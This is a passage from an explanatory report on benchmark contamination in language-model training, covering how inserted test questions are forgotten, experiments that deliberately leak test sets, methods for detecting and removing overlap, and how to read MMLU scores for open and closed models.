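To see how quickly the effect fades, they trained the same model again and inserted all the copies between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, every level of repetition still raised accuracy. At 140, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage over the held-out ones. The effect disappeared only when the later text was new. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, the effect levelled off above zero.

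The gain from training on benchmark questions also faded in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues trained an unfinished version of OLMo 7B on four copies of every question in HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then did 13% of the remaining training on ordinary text, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, while accuracy on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy was no longer significantly higher than before the exposure.

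Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each update. After T further updates, the share of an early update that remains is:

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each update, and λ sets the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 more updates. In the experiments, the models' advantage on the inserted questions faded faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that by the end of training, OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimates are rough because an early update also affects the model through the updates that follow it, and because they had to assume a λ for Llama 3.

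A question that appeared only once, early in a long training run, therefore probably adds nothing measurable to a model's score. Popular exam questions are different because they appear on many pages and recur throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found that copies had the strongest effect when spread evenly over training, even compared with copies concentrated near the end.

Meta's 14-point estimate for Llama 3 on HellaSwag hardly varies with model size. Both the 8B and 405B models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8B model and about 37 for the 405B model. Given the results above, memorised copies should therefore have helped the 405B model much more. That model had less room to improve, but the similar estimates are another reason to think that the flagged questions were mostly easier.

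Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, reached similar conclusions about forgetting with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They removed documents from DCLM-baseline that matched the texts they planned to insert, so that they knew exactly how many copies of each text the corpus contained. They then inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, including ones from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, up to 256 times each. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

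Post-training can increase a remaining effect of contamination. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models with clean and contaminated pretraining after the same post-training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning widened the contaminated model's lead, so testing only the base model may understate the effect on the final model.

### Whole test sets late in training

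Copies that arrive late leave the model little time to forget. Godey and colleagues tried an extreme version of this with Gaperon, their family of English and French models. In the last phase of training, which for the 8B model covered 100 billion of its 4 trillion tokens, they mixed in the test sets of benchmarks, including versions with the answer options shuffled. They called these models Garlic. The Pepper models trained on the same number of tokens, including some benchmarks' training questions but not the test sets. The table gives their accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt:

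| Benchmark | Pepper 8B | Garlic 8B | Pepper 24B | Garlic 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.0% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 79.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.9% | 59.2% | 55.9% | 70.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 82.1% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 89.9% |
| HellaSwag | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 88.3% |

As in the insertion experiments, larger models gained more. The smallest Garlic model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than 2 points on HellaSwag and almost nothing on ARC-Challenge.

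These results are modest for models that had trained on the answers. Test data had to make up 16% of the mix before the 8B model matched the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. At the higher ratios, the model went through the test data hundreds of times and still didn't reach a perfect score. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept it from memorising everything. Differences in format may also have mattered, because Bordt and colleagues tested their models on exactly the text they had inserted. When Godey and colleagues raised the share of test data above 75%, accuracy collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the training format.

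The Garlic models also did better on some benchmarks that were not in the mix. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8B model's score rose from 39.4% to between 55% and 56%, depending on the share of test data. The model may have learned facts useful for CareQA from MMLU's medical questions. Its score rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, and changed by about a point or less on two other benchmarks.

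Garlic 8B may also have learned the multiple-choice format. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, which show a model how to answer, raised Pepper 8B's MMLU score by 8.7 points but Garlic 8B's by 2.7. Garlic's gain on MMLU therefore probably comes from both remembered answers and practice with the format. The comparison can't separate the two because no MMLU questions were held out.

After the extra training, the 8B models' stories received lower ratings from another language model. Ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point on a five-point scale, while those for grammar hardly changed.

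### Gains on questions outside the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR's 250 murder mysteries into two random halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on one half and held out the other, then tested the model on both. The fine-tuning examples included step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. In other runs, they replaced the original mysteries with rewritten versions or with the most similar non-duplicate texts from Olmo 3's training data.

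| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the half used | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% on the benchmark | 66.0% on the benchmark |
| Original mysteries | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Rewritten mysteries, three versions | 85.7% to 87.5% | 86.0% to 87.9% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | Not applicable | 65.3% to 68.6% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on original or rewritten mysteries. An audit would miss nearly all of this gain, because training on one half also raised accuracy on the clean half. Even if an auditor flagged exactly the 125 original mysteries used for fine-tuning, the model does only 0.6 points better on them than on the clean half. The estimated performance gain would therefore be 0.3 points, although accuracy rose by more than 21.

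The model probably learned how to solve this type of puzzle, since all the mysteries have a similar structure. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because accuracy on another set of mysteries, True Detective, stayed flat. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective throughout. Some of the gain may also come from imitating Claude's reasoning, since solutions from a better model led to larger gains.

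They then repeated the experiment with a lower, more realistic share of duplicates. In Olmo 3's data, they had estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP programming exercise. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with rewritten mysteries, four for each mystery in one half. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with one that had trained on ordinary examples only:

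| Model | Gain on the half with duplicates | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

For Olmo 3, part of the gap opened because the comparison model got worse. The two models did equally well on the other half at the fifth pass, but the comparison model's accuracy on that half then fell from 57.4% to 51.0% by the tenth pass.

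The rate is realistic for MBPP but less clearly so for MuSR, because Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of its questions in the data they searched. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also made murder mysteries 5% of all the examples. The experiment shows what could happen to a benchmark whose questions people often rewrite, but it isn't evidence that Olmo 3's actual MuSR score is 10 points too high.

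Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on original MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those exercises but by only 2.4 on the rest. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on original puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the half used for training and by 6.5 on the other half, while training on rewritten puzzles hardly helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so these figures are hard to interpret.

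The best evidence for MMLU and similar benchmarks is the check by Bordt and colleagues, in which heavy exposure to some questions barely changed accuracy on the held-out ones. An auditor can put more trust in a comparison of flagged and clean items when the questions test separate facts, because knowing one historical date doesn't help much with another. The comparison is less reliable for MuSR, where solving one mystery is practice for the next. Even when questions test separate facts, the CareQA result suggests a model can gain from practice with the format.

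### Retraining without the overlap

Researchers can also remove the copies, train the model again and measure how much of a gain remains. Kim and colleagues did this for a gain from selecting training documents. For each document in DCLM, they computed whether it brought the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. They kept the best 20% of documents and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from them. Its accuracy on the seven benchmarks was on average 4.13 points higher than a model trained on randomly chosen documents achieved.

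Copied questions could have caused this lead, since a page that contains benchmark questions has similar vocabulary to the benchmark. To check this, Kim and colleagues first dropped every test question that shared a 13-gram with the corpus. The lead on the remaining questions was 4.16 points. This check is weak because it removed only 161 of 36,934 questions, too few to change the lead much.

Removing overlap from the training data is a stronger check because it changes what the model can learn. Kim and colleagues deleted all documents that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, then selected documents again and retrained both models. The lead fell by 0.73 points to 3.40 points. This drop could be due to chance, because the difference between two such leads has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, estimated from how much accuracy varied between repeated runs.

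They conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gain. This is convincing for long verbatim copies, but not for reworded or very short questions. Their result also shows that a model can do several points better on a benchmark because its training text uses similar words. Comparing flagged and clean questions would miss this gain because it helps with both groups. The gain was specific to the chosen benchmarks. When they selected documents for three other benchmarks and trained a larger model, its accuracy on the original seven was about 1.7 points lower than with random documents.

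### Testing a model when its data is private

If a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can't remove benchmark items from it or count the copies. They can still check whether the model produces information about an item that it is unlikely to have inferred.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They hid one wrong option in each MMLU question and asked OpenAI's models to supply it. A capable model can often work out the right answer, but a specific wrong option is harder to guess because there are usually many possible ones. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%.

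A model can predict some wrong options without having seen the question before. If three options are "rises, rises", "rises, falls" and "falls, rises", the fourth is almost certainly "falls, falls". To find out how much of the 57% comes from such patterns, an auditor would need to test the model on newly written questions in the same style.

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes the option-order test, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The auditor puts a question's options in every possible order and computes the probability the model assigns to each version. If the original order is the most probable, the item counts as leaked. Four options have 24 orders, so a model with no preference would put the original first about 4% of the time. But exam writers often use a natural order, such as listing numbers from smallest to largest, and a model may assign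 that order a higher probability without having trained on the question. The test can also miss real exposure if the web page the model trained on listed the options differently.

Another test is to remove the question and check whether the model still chooses the right answer from the options alone. A model trained on the question may have memorised the correct option. But the right option can also be guessable, for example if it is longer or more carefully worded than the others, so a correct choice is weak evidence of exposure.

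The most direct evidence that a model learned from benchmark questions is that it reproduces them when they are not in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no post-training, reproduced complete questions and their reference answers in this way. It also repeats a comparison in which small changes to programming tasks lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. These drops are harder to interpret, because the changed tasks may be more difficult.

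### Leaking questions on purpose

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, checked how well such tests work by deliberately leaking questions to models. For each of four models, and separately for MMLU and HellaSwag, they chose 600 questions that the model answered incorrectly and to which it assigned an unusually low probability, so that earlier exposure was unlikely. They trained the model on a random 300 of these for ten passes and then ran the tests on all 600.

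They compared the option-order test with two others. In one, they gave the model the options and only the last seven words of the question, and counted the item as leaked if the model answered correctly. This is close to answering from the options alone. In the other, they had the model write out the options and counted the item as leaked if it reproduced at least one of the four. They also tried an option-order test that needs less compute because it shows only two options at a time. For a question with ten options, this reduces the number of versions from more than 3.6 million to 90.

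They scored each test with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that had leaked) and recall (the share of leaked items that the test flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test | F1 on MMLU | F1 on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Last seven words and options | 51% to 69% | 61% to 71% |
| Option order, all 24 orders | 79% to 85% | 78% to 96% |
| Option order, two options at a time | 83% to 87% | 88% to 97% |
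| Reproducing the options | 82% to 88% | 96% to 100% |

Because half of the items had leaked, a test that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The seven-word test was about as good as flagging everything. The other tests clearly detected the leak, and reproducing the options worked almost perfectly on HellaSwag, whose long endings are hard to match by chance.

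The scores would be lower in a real audit, where leaked questions are usually a smaller share of the total. Suppose a test flags 90% of leaked questions and 30% of the others. With equal numbers of leaked and unleaked questions, its F1 is 82%, similar to the results on MMLU. If 50 of 1,000 questions have leaked, the test flags 45 of them along with 285 others, so 14% of its flags are correct.

Hidayat and colleagues found one source of false flags in MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions. These questions all use the same few options, such as "Not wrong, Wrong", so a model can learn the pattern from one question and reproduce it for any other. Moral Scenarios had more flagged questions than any other subject.

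They then used the best test to build cleaned versions of both benchmarks, removing any item for which at least one model reproduced an option and answered the question correctly. This removed 6,547 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (46.6%) but only 38 of HellaSwag's 10,042 (0.4%). The small HellaSwag figure fits the corpus searches, which found hardly any copies of the benchmark itself. The MMLU figure is less certain because of the false flags, and it combines results from all the models.

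Scores on the cleaned MMLU were lower, and Hidayat and colleagues take this as a sign that the original scores partly reflected memorisation. However, removing questions because a model got them right will lower its score even if it memorised nothing. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a test flags 400 at random. The model will have answered about 280 of the flagged questions correctly. Removing those 280 leaves it with 420 correct answers out of 720, so its accuracy falls from 70% to about 58%.

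Removing all flagged questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly, avoids this problem. Hidayat and colleagues also tried this, and some models scored higher than on the original benchmark. GPT-4o moved slightly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash into first place on MMLU, and the other models kept their positions.

### Interpreting a positive or negative result

A positive result is most convincing when the model reproduces something arbitrary, such as a long wrong option that doesn't follow from the others. In that case the model very probably trained on the item or a close copy, but the result doesn't show whether this helped it answer correctly. Among the MMLU questions that Hidayat and colleagues flagged for each model, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 96% correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 51% and DeepSeek 7B 39%. A model may be able to reproduce a question's text but not choose the right option,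 especially if the page it trained on had no answer key.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. It makes recent, heavy exposure to the exact text unlikely, since the better tests, run immediately after training, usually detected questions the model had trained on ten times. They may not detect a few copies from the middle of a long training run, and nobody has shown how many copies they need. A model can also gain from text that these tests aren't designed to detect. The rewritten mysteries raised Olmo 3's accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, although the fine-tuning data contained none of the original stories.

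## Removing overlap and reporting the score

If an audit finds overlap before a model is trained, the developer can delete the matching text from the training data. After training, evaluators can score the model only on questions with no detected overlap, rewrite the questions, or publish the score together with the audit.

### Deleting matches before training

Of these options, only deletion changes the model. It requires access to the training data, and it works only for benchmarks that exist before training begins. Recent open releases differ in which data they clean and how.

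Ettinger and colleagues cleaned Olmo 3's midtraining data and the data for a later stage that extends the model to long documents. They focused on these stages because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Bordt and colleagues' forgetting experiments support this choice for questions that appear once or twice early in training, but less so for popular exam questions.

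The Olmo 3 team removed training data that matched any split of any benchmark in its test suite, because it also scores some benchmarks on questions from their training splits. For multiple-choice questions, it got fewer false matches by comparing the full text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. Much of the overlap came from existing instruction datasets. One of them, Flan, consists of benchmark questions inserted into templates. Some of the datasets contained complete validation or test splits.

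To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues ran the 100-billion-token midtraining stage twice, with and without the matching text. Removing it lowered scores on the reading-comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuAD and on Minerva, a maths benchmark. The cleaning also removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples, which would have given the model legitimate practice, so these drops don't prove memorisation. On a multiple-choice version of SQuAD, the model scored near the maximum either way. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it without the leaked text. Ettinger and colleagues repeat an explanation from the developers of another model, Marin 32B, that the leaked questions were formatted differently from the test.

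The K2 Team used the same tool, Decon, to scan all the training data for *K2-Horizon*, and raised the minimum match from five tokens to eight. The scan covered 208 benchmarks, but the team removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results, deleting every document that scored at least 0.85. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande are not among the 18, although the team used predicted scores on them to choose its mix of training data. Anyone who tests these models on HellaSwag therefore can't assume that the team removed its questions from the training data.

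These are the counts for the multiple-choice benchmarks of exam and science questions, including GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA:

| Benchmark | Matches removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 117,227 | 66,296 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49,468 | 32,728 |
| ARC-Easy | 8,417 | 4,516 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5,852 | 3,818 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | 0 |

Each match here pairs one document with one question, so the counts don't give an overlap rate. Even if all 15,908 MMLU questions had matched, each would have had more than seven matches on average. The K2 Team logged every line it removed, so it could count the distinct questions and publish a rate.

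The counts are also incomplete. They leave out two datasets that the team had not finished cleaning, which contain another 12,616 matches across all benchmarks. For ARC, the team counted only matches with test questions, so the models may have been trained on ARC's training questions. As the team acknowledges, the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

### Adding a language-model judge

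In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes a procedure that also looks for reworded copies. NVIDIA applied it to the two models' post-training data and 30 benchmarks:

1. A program reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. It compares the statement with every benchmark question, using shared runs of 8 and 13 words as well as embedding similarity. For each question, it keeps the 20 samples with the highest combined score and the top two on each measure.
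3. If a pair is similar enough, Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether the sample is a copy, a paraphrase, a problem whose solution gives away the answer, a problem with the same method, or harmless. It also rates the unfair advantage from 0 to 4.
4. The program removes the sample if the judge finds contamination and rates it 3 or 4.

The overlap filter removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. Of these, 1,254 were from MMLU-Pro, about 10% of its 12,032 questions. About 3% of the questions in the other 29 benchmarks matched.

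Part of the 6.0% depends on a broad definition of contamination. The judge can reject a training problem that has different numbers from a test question and shares only its method. In maths or science, such a problem may be ordinary practice.

NVIDIA tested the judge on altered copies of GPQA Diamond questions, mixed with unaltered MMLU-Pro questions as distractors. The judge recognised 79.1% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged one of the 12,032 distractors. The 79.1% may understate how well it finds recognisable copies, because some were altered so heavily that the original question could not be identified from the text. With all its signals combined, the procedure found every verbatim copy, 93% of paraphrases and 79% of translations, but only 55% of copies with missing words.

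The test is less informative about false alarms, because an MMLU-Pro question is usually about a different problem from any GPQA question, while real training data contains many near-misses, such as textbook exercises on the same principle. The judge also receives only the candidates that the less compute-intensive measures select, so it can't recover a copy they miss.

NVIDIA describes no such check of the pretraining data. A judge is practical for post-training data because the dataset is small and the first two steps leave few pairs. Trillions of tokens of web text would leave far more pairs to judge.

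### How much text to delete

The K2 Team deletes the whole document when it finds a match. This loses little text, since the highest match rate in any dataset was 0.026% of documents. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that deletes only the matching words and up to 200 characters on each side, then splits the document at the gap. It discards a document only if this splits it more than ten times. This method keeps the rest of a long page, but it would also keep an explanation of the answer further down.

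*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a trade-off with no known optimum, in which aggressive filters can weaken a model and lenient ones leave scores inflated. The measured losses from filtering have been small. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) compares models trained with and without text that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks. Removing the text slightly lowered English scores. French scores changed little for models trained on selected data and rose for the baseline trained on unselected data. These mixed results suggest that much of the difference is noise, and the small fall in English could reflect either less memorisation or the loss of useful training text.

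After deleting matches, developers can scan the data again to check their work. Kim and colleagues did this on samples of a million documents from each cleaned training set and found no matches. By the rule for a sample with no hits, fewer than about 3 documents per million still match, or fewer than about 380 in a set of 126 million. But a second scan with the same matching rule will miss the same copies as the first. Gowtham and colleagues call their training data "contamination-free" after removing 243 documents, but their tool searches only for exact and nearly exact copies, so "no matches at this threshold" would be more accurate.

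### Blocking sources and hiding answers

Benchmark makers can try to avoid the need for deletion by telling developers which websites to avoid. Avoiding the links on MMLU's list would have prevented only 1.5% of the overlap that Li found, or 21% if developers had blocked the linked websites entirely. The list was of limited use because the links soon expired and the questions spread to other sites.

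A newer list could do better, because Li also found that copies were concentrated on a small number of websites. But someone would have to keep the list up to date, and blocking a whole study site would remove lessons and questions that aren't in any benchmark.

Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find and remove files containing the benchmark. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily remove the string, and that the benchmark's original sources never contained it. The second problem is serious for exam questions, which were often online before the benchmark existed.

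Another approach is to withhold the test answers, as HellaSwag and C-Eval did. Li observes that evaluation platforms then switched to the validation questions, whose answers are public. Withholding answers makes a benchmark harder to use, so it may not protect the benchmark in practice.

### Scoring only the clean questions

Once a model is trained, the simplest remedy is to leave out the flagged questions. This requires no retraining or new questions, but the resulting score is for a different test. If the flagged questions were easier than the rest, the clean score will be lower even if the model memorised nothing. The auditor can reduce this effect by weighting the clean questions so that each subject keeps its original share of the benchmark. Removing only the flagged questions that a model answered correctly, as Hidayat and colleagues did for their cleaned MMLU, automatically lowers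 the score.

Comparing several models is harder because each has different training data and therefore a different clean subset. A fair comparison uses only questions that are clean for all of them. If audits of two models each flagged 30% of a 1,000-question benchmark, and the two sets of flags were independent, only 490 questions would remain. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error for each score would grow from 2.8 to 4.1 points. The actual loss is usually smaller because the same popular questions tend to appear in every corpus.

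### Rewriting the questions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, built a replacement for MMLU from new questions. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, removed duplicates and badly formed items, and had GPT-4o rate difficulty. After three language models had checked the questions for quality and harmful content, 20,000 remained. The researchers then made three changes to reduce the benefit of having seen the originals:

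- GPT-4o rephrased each question. For example, "What is the rule h*x = x*h called?" became "What is the term for the rule h*x = x*h?"
- A program shuffled the options.
- In half of the questions, chosen at random, the program replaced one option with "None of the other choices". If it replaced the correct option, the new one became the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues published 10,000 questions for validation and kept the other 10,000 private as the test set. All 50 models they compared scored between 3.2 and 18.6 points lower on the new test than on MMLU. The top five stayed in the same order. Lower down, Qwen2-72B and Gemma 2 9B each fell seven places, while Gemma 2 27B rose six.

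Among models that moved at least three places, seven fell by a total of 36 places and nine rose by a total of 34. The average fall was larger than the average rise mainly because fewer models fell, since total falls and total rises must be equal across a whole ranking. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that contamination may be the reason. Some of the movement also comes from the baseline, where the scores labeled "MMLU" for six Qwen2.5 models are actually from MMLU-Redux.

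The drop in accuracy mixes several causes. Zhao and colleagues applied the changes one after another to both sets of questions, which makes it possible to separate some of them. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Version of the questions | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Rephrased | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Rephrased and shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| Rephrased, shuffled and some options replaced | 79.8% | 73.4% |

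GPT-4o scored 14.6 points lower on the finished MMLU-CF than on MMLU. The gap was already 8.2 points before Zhao and colleagues rewrote any questions. They had deliberately chosen harder questions, centred on level 6 of a ten-level scale, while nearly a third of MMLU was below level 4. Replacing options added another 4.5 points, and they acknowledge that this makes questions harder. Rephrasing and shuffling, which should leave the difficulty about the same, added only 1.9 points.

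On MMLU, rephrasing and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points, 1.1 points more than on the new questions. This extra loss was 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. It is a better sign of memorised wording than the 14.6-point drop, but it is small enough that chance could account for part of it. It could also be too low. The new questions came from public web pages, so the models may have memorised some of those too, and a model that learned an answer from a copied question may still recognise the question in different words.

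Keeping the test private prevents people from reposting it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors. Zhao and colleagues also withhold their sources, so nobody else can audit the originals. To test a commercial model, they have to send it the questions through the developer's API. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers may store these questions and train later models on them.

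The public and private halves of MMLU-CF have the same mix of subjects and difficulty, and models currently score about the same on both. If a future model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should publish overlap statistics or training data whenever they report results on a public test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. They reviewed models from 30 developers with results released before September 2024. Four had open training data and five had a published overlap analysis. For the other 21, the developers did not provide enough information.

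The standard for passing was low, since Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of the methods. GPT-4 passed, although its audit left out the fine-tuning data. A developer could also pass by choosing a rule that flags very little. Readers therefore need the details of the audit as well as the rate. The table lists what to report and fills it in for the search of DCLM-baseline by Xu and colleagues:

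| Entry | What to state | Example: MMLU in DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus and dates | Name and version, training stages covered, whole corpus or sample, date of the latest text | All of DCLM-baseline, with text up to 2022 |
| Item text | Which part of the item, which split, how many questions | Question only, 1,000 test questions |
| Rule | Unit and length of a match, normalisation, edits allowed | 50-character strings, exactly as written |
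| Threshold | The value and the reason for it | At least 80% of strings, following Meta |
| Overlap rate | Questions flagged and checked, with the margin of error | 277 of 1,000, or 27.7% ± 2.8 points |
| Share with answers | Flagged questions that appear with their correct answer | About 83% across 24 benchmarks, not given for MMLU alone |
| Full and clean scores | Both scores, the number of questions behind each, and the prompt | None, because the search tested no model |

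The rule for detecting overlap is the part of a report that most often lacks detail. Nguyen and colleagues set a good example by listing every step in order, from standardising Unicode characters to forming 13-grams. Publishing an overlap score for each question would help even more, because readers could apply their own threshold.

### Reading a score from an open-data model

*DataComp-LM* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on DCLM-baseline, scored 51.8% on MMLU. The example in the table puts the corpus's overlap rate at about 28%. That rate is probably too high for this model, and so may exaggerate how inflated the score is, because the model trained on only about 280 billion of the corpus's 3.8 trillion tokens. Many questions with just one or two copies in the corpus would not have been in that share.

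To remove the overlap, the researchers searched for pages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its options, and deleted the matching strings. This rule was broad and produced many false matches, so it is unlikely that many verbatim copies remained. They then trained the model again, and the new model scored 52.7%.

With about 14,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 0.9-point rise has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so it could be chance. Based on sampling error alone, the overlap could have raised the original score by at most about 0.3 points. Random differences between training runs would allow somewhat more. Readers can therefore treat the 51.8% as nearly free of inflation from verbatim copies. Reworded questions could still have helped the model, and a larger model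 could have memorised more of the same text.

### Reading a score from a closed-data model

Zhao and colleagues list an MMLU score of 88.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 without its training data. The margin of error from the number of questions is about 0.5 points. The uncertainty from overlap is larger, because auditors have no corpus to search and no clean score to compare with the reported one.

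Outside searches can supply a plausible range for the share of questions exposed. About a quarter of MMLU was online in nearly its original wording by 2023, and a more recent Google search found 45%. If exposure raised accuracy on a quarter of the questions by 3 points, the full score would be 0.75 points too high. If it raised accuracy on 45% of them by 10 points, the score would be 4.5 points too high. Nobody has measured either gain for GPT-4o, so these figures show only how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

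In the rewriting test, GPT-4o lost 1.1 points more on MMLU than on the new questions. This result is compatible with a small amount of inflation, but the test can't set an upper limit on it.

The score is more useful for comparing models that are far apart than for ranking close ones. On MMLU, GPT-4o leads Llama 3.3 70B by 1.7 points, and a difference in exposure could produce a gap that small. On the private MMLU-CF test, its lead is 4.6 points. MMLU-CF's harder questions may suit one model better than the other, but the larger lead makes it unlikely that GPT-4o is ahead only because it memorised more of MMLU.
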